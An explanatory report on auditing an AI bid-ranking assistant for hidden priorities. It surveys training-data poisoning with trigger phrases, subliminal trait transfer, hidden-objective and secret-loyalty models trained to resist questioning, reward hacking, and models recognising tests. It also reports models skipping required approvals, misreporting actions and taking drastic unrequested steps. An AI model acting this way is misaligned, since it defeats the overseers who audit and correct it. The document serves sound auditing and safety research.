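An *influence function* estimates how an answer would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and other researchers brought it to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a training example z on a quantity f is

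I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the trained weights. The auditor chooses f, which might be the logarithm of the probability that the assistant answers "reject" to a certain bid. The gradient ∇f lists how much f would change with a small increase in each weight. L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example, and ∇L is the corresponding list for the loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

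H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse determines how far the extra weight on z would move the model. Where the loss is nearly flat, the weights can move a long way without much increasing the loss on the other examples.

For a model with one weight and 1,000 training examples, where ∇f is 2, H is 4 and ∇L for one example is −6, that example's influence is −2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3. Adding another copy would raise f by about 3/1,000, or 0.003, and removing the example would lower it by about the same amount.

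Nobody can calculate H⁻¹ exactly for a real model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights. This is rarely true of a language model, and when it isn't, the inverse may not exist. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse once a small constant is added to its diagonal. They approximated this matrix using a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller ones.

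"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages merely shared short phrases with the reply. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. These results suggest that keyword searches miss much of what influences a large model. Influence was also spread over many passages, so deleting a handful would rarely remove a behaviour.

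Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training text and left out fine-tuning, which strongly affects how an assistant behaves. They also checked their estimates against a mathematical approximation of retraining rather than actually retraining the model.

### Tests against actual retraining

Later researchers directly compared the predicted changes in a model's loss with the actual ones. They removed random portions of the training set, retrained the model each time, and calculated the rank correlation between the two, where 0 is the result expected by chance.

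Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because of errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, confirmed that a more accurate approximation significantly improves attribution.

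In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided the approximation by working backwards through every training step to calculate how each example affected the final model. On a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, their predictions of the effect of removing a random 1% of the data had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while older methods did no better than chance. However, explaining each answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The predictions also become less accurate as more data is removed, and the method requires an exactly repeatable training run.

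Lee and colleagues then applied MAGIC to models they trained from scratch. Over a whole run of about 30,000 steps, 45% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. After they limited that growth, the correlation was only 0.17 to 0.22, which could easily be chance. Over windows of 100 steps, it was 0.86 to 0.99 for their larger model. But when they repeated a window with a different random seed, the new ranking of individual passages was almost unrelated to the first.

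Patterns for whole categories of data did recur. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Part of the difference arose because the worked examples had the same format as the test. Still, an auditor can more safely attribute a behaviour to a source, such as the vendor's archive of old rankings, than to a single document.

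Attribution is also harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. In one task, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when a single document stated each fact, but only 45% when 50 documents did. Simple word matching did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

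Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual loss, which multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A word the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much, even though it may be the word that taught the model the fact. They removed this factor and scored each document by its ten strongest words. In a separate retraining test, removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest reduced the model's factual accuracy by 46% with these changes, compared with 30% without them.

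For the purchasing office, influence estimates look most promising on a vendor's fine-tuning set. They do worst on information repeated across many documents, such as a country's reputation, which is spread over thousands of articles. None of the tests would justify naming particular web pages as the source of a commercial model's preference.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

An auditor who reads a sample of the training data may miss the few documents that cause a behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not.

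The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Most people had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered and the amount of clean data hardly did. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

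If 250 such documents were among the 3.2 billion in OLMo's training set, a reviewer who read a million at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing any of them. Testing the finished model would not help much either, unless the tester happened to use the trigger. But the result does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial model penalise a country's suppliers. Writing gibberish is a crude behaviour, the models were small by current standards, and the study did not test whether a subtle preference could be taught this way.

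### Subliminal learning

Even reading every document might not be enough to trace a behaviour, because one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025, as described in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

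Gisler, He and Qiu tested ordinary sentences by having models that favoured a particular animal paraphrase statements on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases. Training on the remaining paraphrases raised a model's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral model. The effects for wolves and elephants were 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when every training sentence disparaged them.

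However, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it depended on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with additions of moderate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt changed. In one setting, a model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, although *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested.

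These conditions are less reassuring than the word "artifact" suggests, because a vendor may well use LoRA, and a product that always runs with the same system prompt provides the matching context. Nief and colleagues also could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler, He and Qiu used, because OpenAI does not publish how it works. The evidence is strongest when both models are copies of the same original, so a vendor should be most careful when training a model on its own output.

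Influence functions do not depend on what a text says, so they might find such data where a reader cannot. Weckbecker and colleagues tested this on three models, with three animals each. In one model with a hidden preference for dogs, the 30% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the whole effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants in the same model, and in three of the nine combinations it was no better than chance at separating whole examples. Scoring single tokens worked more consistently. The auditor must know which trait to look for before calculating any scores.

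### Provenance records and requests to the vendor

A *provenance record* lists where each part of a training set came from, when the developer collected it, and how the developer filtered or edited it. For text that a model wrote, the record should include the model's name and the instructions it was given. Dataset documentation summarises the same information for the whole set. These records can contain information that isn't apparent from the text. For example, nobody could tell from a sentence about microscopes that a dolphin-loving model had paraphrased it, but an auditor could identify the model from the record and test it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the source model as defences that may still work when filtering fails.

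A record of where training data came from does not measure how much the data influenced the model, and it is usually the developer's own account. A web address does not identify who planted a text on the page. The developer can sign a hash of the data, as it can sign the weights, so that an auditor knows she is searching the registered files, but the signature does not prove that the model was trained only on those files.

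If the data stays closed, the purchasing office can still make several requests:

| Request | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The vendor's own fine-tuning examples | Whether they mark down foreign bids |
| Access to the model as it was before the vendor's training | Whether the penalty was already there |
| The names of any models that wrote training examples, and permission to test them | Whether a source model has the same penalty |
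| Results of searches that the developer runs for the office | Whether the training text is unusually negative about one country |
| A version retrained without the suspect examples | Whether those examples caused the penalty |

The comparison with the earlier model is especially useful because it requires no training data. The office runs the same paired bids on both versions, with the same system prompt and documents. If a supplier's country lowers its score by 0.2 points in the earlier version and 4 points in the vendor's, the vendor's training is responsible for most of the penalty. If the penalty is 4 points in both, the vendor's examples are probably not the source, and the office needs the developer's help.

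When the developer runs the searches, the office should ask for counts and sample passages, not just a conclusion. The office can also add to the search list a few phrases from well-known public web pages that the developer says it used. If the search misses those, finding no hostile articles about a country's suppliers is weak evidence that the training data contains none.

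## Auditing a model for hidden priorities

The purchasing office could write a test for the supplier's country because it already suspected that the country mattered. In a *behavioural audit*, the auditor at first knows only that the model may favour something it should not. She varies the model's inputs and situations until she has a suspicion precise enough to test. The hardest thing to find is a *hidden objective*, a goal that shapes the model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose.

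Random prompts are a poor way to search. Suppose the assistant adds points to one company's bids, but only in tenders for emergency repairs, and this combination occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The chance that n random cases include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

With 1,000 cases, the auditor has about a 10% chance of encountering the combination, and she would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If she guesses that emergency tenders matter and tests only those, about 300 are enough for the same chance, provided the combination occurs in 1 of every 100. She also has to recognise the behaviour when she sees it, which is difficult because a bid scored three points too high looks ordinary.

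### The blind auditing game

Measuring whether auditors can find a hidden objective requires someone else to know what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises a contest that Marks and colleagues organised for this purpose. One group of researchers trained a model that secretly exploits invented errors in reward models. Researchers later used the same kind of model to test natural language autoencoders.

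The model exploited the 47 errors it had practised and five more that the researchers had held back. The only thing connecting habits such as putting chocolate in recipes is the belief that reward models like them. This was good evidence that the model had learned a general objective, pleasing reward models, rather than 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. Three received a sample of its training data, but the fourth could only query the model. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the model's other habits with the same cause.

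The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams had found clues in several ways. In conversation, the model added chocolate to a sushi recipe and gave a vague culinary reason. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors began its answer for it in the form of private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. The decisive step was finding the very small part of the training data that described the 52 errors. A team could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

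On the fastest team, a single researcher found those documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that became active until they found one that responds to documents about errors in reward models. An ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same sentence worked just as well, which weakened the initial impression that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was concealing.

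The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from a symptom. A search based on a recipe for a chocolate omelette returns more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for errors in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

The contest is weak evidence about which kind of access matters most, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw. The country penalty would be such a flaw if it came from years of news reports.

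Some of the questioning techniques also failed on a later model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and tried two techniques from the original study. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a third-person text about an assistant with strange habits. On the original model, these revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. After the replica was trained to resist questioning, both rates were nearly zero. A sparse autoencoder feature did become active at the words where the replica exploited an error, but nobody ran a new contest to test whether an auditor would notice it.

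### Automated auditors

A contest between people takes up researchers' time, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer. Developers therefore increasingly use one language model to audit another. The best-known tool is *Petri*, an open-source program from Anthropic, and its findings now appear in the system cards of several developers. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how an audit runs:

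1. A person writes a *seed instruction*, which describes the kind of situation to test.
2. An auditor model invents a scenario that fits it and writes the messages that the target model receives.
3. When the target calls a tool, the auditor model makes up the result.
4. The auditor model continues for many turns, and can go back and try another approach.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several kinds of misconduct.

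Petri can run hundreds of such conversations, but it tests only the kinds of situations its seed instructions describe. The 2.0 release came with 181 seed instructions, and probably few of them resemble a tender for pumps. The purchasing office could write its own, such as an instruction to have the assistant rank bids when one bidder belongs to the company that supplies the assistant. If a transcript looks suspicious, the office can turn it into a paired-input test by running the same bids again with that bidder assigned to an unrelated owner.

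### AuditBench

To compare auditing tools, researchers need many flawed models and an auditor that can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Some models flatter every user, others invent citations about AI safety, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to admit it using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

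The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while it questioned the target, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a second model judged any guess correct. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
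| Many varied openings of plain text, which the target continues | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions, with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, another model wrote the varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%).

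Variety helped, for example, with a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the target model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who mentioned working there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions. Similarly, if a vendor had fine-tuned the bid-ranking assistant on tenders with a favoured bidder, the assistant might mention that company when writing messages as a purchasing officer.

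Despite Petri's lower score, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users who are wrong more often with Petri's summaries (41 of 64 runs) than with ordinary chat (17). It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare less often with the summaries (37 runs, compared with 60). Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's default seed instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so the result reflects those instructions more than the method.

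Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easier targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training not to admit it, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. Across all models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by nearly 4 percentage points. The hardest group had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. The average success rate on that group was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

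The scoring behind these figures is lenient, since the auditor succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right and is not penalised for the other nine. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. However, the figures probably understate what the tools can do, because a small model did the auditing and a stronger agent might use them better.

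### From evidence to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools, when tested on their own, produced output that clearly pointed to the planted behaviour, but the auditing agent did no better with them. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes.

Agents often fail to use the tools they are given, or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could supply the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would have written anyway, which did not steer the target towards unusual responses.

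Noisy evidence can also distract an agent from a better line of inquiry. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it hardly ever raised on its own. Steering models towards honesty had a worse effect, because they often confessed to faults they did not have.

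The hardest step is forming the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong lead, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly excited over the course of a conversation. The Petri summaries described this behavior, but the agent reported sycophancy.

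Internal tools helped with some targets. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs through chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only varied the prompts, so this case doesn't justify demanding access to the weights.

Because of this gap, a list of the tools used is poor evidence of an audit's quality. The purchasing office can instead test the auditor with a small blind game before buying an audit. A colleague adds a secret instruction to the system prompt in some copies of the assistant, for example to favour bidders with ISO certificates, and leaves other copies alone. The auditor, who can't see the system prompts, reports on all the copies. The results show which instructions she finds and how often she raises a false alarm. Success in this game is a minimum qualification,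 because a priority in the weights may be harder to find than one in the prompt.

### Artificial test models as evidence

All these success rates come from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and the training method affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a useful model organism must meet three conditions. It must show the planted behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present. It must remain about as capable as the original model. Its writing and activations must also look natural, with no obvious trace of the extra training.

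Many published model organisms fail the second or third condition. In one collection, researchers trained models to answer questions, such as whether to buy a car, with only yes or no according to a secret rule. When Wang and colleagues asked one of these models to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. An auditor who relied on its explanations would have learned nothing, though a model with the same rule but intact abilities might have revealed it. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on example answers, restored much of the lost ability.

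They then planted three biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions. One version tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. These biases are closer to the purchasing office's problem than flattery or chocolate is, because each is a slight preference for one answer when a particular detail is present. An auditor model examined 163 trained versions. It was given ten answers that displayed the bias before it began, a large advantage over a real auditor.

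The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Internal tools helped with race, but steering made audits of the age bias worse. When the auditor used only queries, its success closely followed how often a model mentioned the patient's sex, age or race in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Audits without internal access may therefore work best on biases that a model writes down, and a country penalty that the reasoning never mentions would be hard to find.

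The quality of the test models also correlated with how much they revealed, but the direction varied. Versions with the racial bias revealed more about it through the Jacobian lens if they had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), while versions with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not prove that realism changes what an audit finds. Because the correlations have opposite signs, nobody can apply a simple correction to the published success rates.

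The same caution applies to AuditBench. Wang and colleagues list it among the collections whose makers measured only the planted behaviour, although its paper reports some checks for damage to instruction following. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that extra training on a narrow subject may leave traces that a naturally acquired flaw would not. The two methods of planting a behaviour also produced very different rankings of the tools. A tool that succeeds on these models therefore still needs testing on others, though failure on them is a useful warning.

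### Setting instructions and interests against each other

An auditor can search more systematically for priorities by giving a model conflicting demands, so that it has to favour one. A *model specification*, or constitution, is a document of principles used in training, in which developers describe how they want such conflicts resolved. These documents have gaps and contradictions, which leave something else to determine the model's choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers in training must then use their own discretion.

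In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these gaps on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a manager has to address the board in half an hour and wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will certainly halve costs, with no caveats. They also wrote versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other, because users with strong opinions are harder to satisfy with a neutral reply.

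Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0, an answer that strongly opposes the value, to 6, one that strongly favours it, and then placed every answer on that scale. The disagreement on a request x is

D(x) = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If four models score 6, 6, 2 and 2 for candour and all score 4 for loyalty, the disagreement is 2. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 or more as high. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

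Disagreement among the models was a good guide to faults in the specification. Three judge models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges found that all five answers broke the specification in 0.7% of cases where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves are likely to be at fault, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictory principles in such cases. But the judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the same principles differently.

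The office can apply this to its own instructions by having three or four models rank the same bids under the same tender rules and looking closely at the tenders where they disagree. Some disagreements will come from a rule that does not specify how to weigh a low price against a slow delivery. But if every model learned the same prejudice about a country from the same news, they would all agree and the method would miss it.

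Zhang and colleagues also reported differences in character between companies' models. Answers stressed ethical responsibility more often when they came from Claude models, emotional depth when they came from Gemini, and efficiency when they came from the OpenAI models or Grok. All twelve models are now out of date. A Claude model identified the values in these answers, which is a weakness because five of the twelve models compared were Claude models.

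The auditor needs a controlled version of the conflict to attribute a choice to a priority. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) keeps the user's request the same and swaps which of two values the system prompt puts first. If the answer changes with the swap, the model follows the stated order. If the answer favors the same value both times, the model has a preference that the instruction does not override. The office could run the same bids twice, first with an instruction to put the office's interests before the vendor's, and then with the order reversed.

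When instructions conflict and don't say which takes priority, models often follow one without telling the user. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on pairs of incompatible roles with equal authority. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, but in only 22% when doing an actual task. In 45% of the task answers, they followed one role and dropped the other.

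For one pair of roles, a buyer and a seller, the models sided with the buyer in 48% of answers and with the seller in 14%. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 62% leaned towards the buyer and 30% were in the middle. A purchasing office might welcome this lean, but a vendor that also serves suppliers might well write a prompt that asks the assistant to be fair to both sides. If an answer sounded balanced, the supplier could not tell from it that the assistant had favoured the buyer.

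Averages can conceal such preferences. Across all eight pairs of roles, 52% of the one-sided answers favoured the first role and 48% the second, although individual pairs were strongly tilted towards one role. Switching between three ways of assigning both roles changed how the models appeared to resolve the conflict almost nine times as much as simple paraphrasing did, but had much less effect on which side they favoured. An auditor should therefore score which side an answer favours, and not just whether the model presents it as a compromise.

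*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how a researcher elicits them. A model that puts fairness first in a multiple-choice question may not do so when filling in a score sheet. The office should therefore test conflicts between priorities within real ranking tasks.

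### Secret loyalties

The most serious kind of hidden priority is a deliberate one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the *principal*, without disclosure to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. An assistant that a company openly instructs to recommend its own products does not meet this definition, and customers can take the instruction into account. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions fall somewhere in between, because they were unannounced but visible.

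*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments in which auditors missed narrow secret loyalties when they had only black-box access and did not know whom the loyalty was meant to benefit.

The office therefore can't rule out a secret loyalty because open-ended questioning found nothing. It can instead start with the possible beneficiaries and test for bias towards each one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes this as the defender's main advantage, because a secret loyalty has a particular principal, while a model that goes wrong by accident may do so in any direction. The office can list everyone who would gain from biased rankings, such as the vendor, its owners, the model's developer and the regular bidders, then swap their names in otherwise identical bids. Twenty candidates require twenty comparisons,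 with the usual correction for multiple tests. The loyalty could still depend on a circumstance that the test bids lack, so the office should also ask who had access to the model during training and check the records.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

All of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in the audit as in deployment. This may not be true if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might suppress a hidden priority, or it might behave worse than usual if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

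Researchers have three main ways to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, which gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can ask the model directly, which probably gives something closer to a maximum, because the question raises the possibility. Or they can look for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

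*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or a benchmark. The transcript's score is the share of questions on which the model answers "evaluation". Across 12 models, the AUROC for distinguishing evaluations from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested distinguished them best.

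Part of such a score can come from the wrong cue, such as which model wrote the transcript. Every judge rated real transcripts from Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real use, when it should have explained none. A set of questions that works well on one model can also lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Comparisons between models therefore need care. Li and colleagues stress that they measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models do so unprompted or act on it.

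Asking a model whether it was being tested can suggest the opposite trend from reading its reasoning for unprompted remarks about testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, but spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

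Internal methods do not yet close this gap reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tested whether ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles could predict which answers would contain the sign. They built all of these on the original model so that none could simply detect the sign. None consistently did better than chance, even though the trained model mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-question formatting. They did not test natural language autoencoders.

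### What recognition does to a clean result

If a model passes 300 random tests without a failure, its failure rate is ordinarily no more than about 1%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30 are informative, and its failure rate in real use could be up to about 10%. The auditor does not know which 30 these were, and usually cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise 10% of the tests or 50%.

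This calculation assumes the worst about what the model does when it recognises a test, and the evidence for that assumption is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely a model behaved by altering its internal signal of being tested or by editing remarks about the test in its reasoning. They also cite a 2026 study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. Ahlqvist and colleagues say that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. Test recognition therefore makes a clean result weaker evidence by an unknown amount. A bad result remains almost as informative, because a model that penalises foreign bids has shown that behaviour even if it recognised the test.

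Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness with every safety result. This seems reasonable for a buyer to request, since the developer already has the transcripts needed to produce the measure.

### Making tests more realistic

Automated audits are easy to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study in which models rated Petri transcripts as less realistic than transcripts of real use in 95% of comparisons. The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, the auditor model drafts four versions of each action. An instance of the target model criticises each version, the auditor revises it twice, and the target picks the one that looks most like real use. In the second, the target runs inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tool descriptions match the product's.

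The measure of success is how often the target model judges an audit transcript more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

| Target model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The coding program raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 on a separate set of programming scenarios, but only to 2% or 3% for the other four models tested. The two remedies together worked better than either alone. Explicit suspicion also became less common, although GPT-5.5 had expressed little to begin with. Most of the rates are still far below 50%, so the stronger models can nearly always identify the audit. Instances of the target model did both the selecting and the final judging, so some of the gain may reflect that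 model's own idea of realism. The measure would also fail if a model gave dishonest answers about what it recognised.

Realism also changed which problems the audits found, so an auditor using only the original scenarios would have focused on the wrong ones. The revised scenarios were less blatant and developed more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the harm was explicit, but it went along with them when they were embedded in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often skipped required approvals and reported actions it had not carried out. GPT-5.5's misconduct score fell because much of its earlier misconduct had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that the realistic scenarios no longer provoked.

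Revising the audits for realism also made them drift from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. Its criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to let the auditor model continue for 235 turns instead of 30. The worst behaviour this found was more severe than in the realistic audits, but the transcripts were much less convincing. The longer search is therefore better for finding as many faults as possible, and realistic audits are better when the auditor wants to rely on a clean result.

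The purchasing office can make realistic tests more easily than any of these researchers, because it owns real tenders. It can take completed ones from its archive, change the supplier's details consistently, and submit them through the normal product with the usual system prompt and retrieval. Each version should go into a separate session with memory of earlier sessions switched off, since two nearly identical bids in one conversation would reveal the test. Before relying on the results, the office can show the model pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from ordinary work, and ask which is real. If the model picks correctly about half the time, it probably cannot tell them apart. If it is nearly always right, its explanations may indicate which details to fix, such as company names that do not exist.

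## Combining the evidence into a decision

The purchasing office now has several results that it cannot add together. Suppose that changing the supplier's country moved scores by 0.3 points more than repeated runs do, that the chains of thought never mentioned a country, and that the vendor says its fine-tuning examples contain no foreign bids. The office can organize these results in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A written assurance case lets the official who approves the assistant, or a supplier who later challenges a ranking, see which result supports which part of the claim.

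Engineers have long used such arguments, called *safety cases*, for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the nuclear industry in 1965 as an early example and lists later uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them to AI developers and defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A sound case for using an assistant to rank pump bids would therefore not support using it to sort job applications.

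### The case for the bid-ranking assistant

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) summarises the vocabulary of the international standard ISO/IEC 15026. In the standard, a conclusion follows from smaller claims, called premises, in a stated context, and a justification explains why the premises are enough. Confidence in the conclusion depends on both the premises and the justification. If the office's premises cover the model but not the document store, they can all be true while an old memo still lowers the scores.

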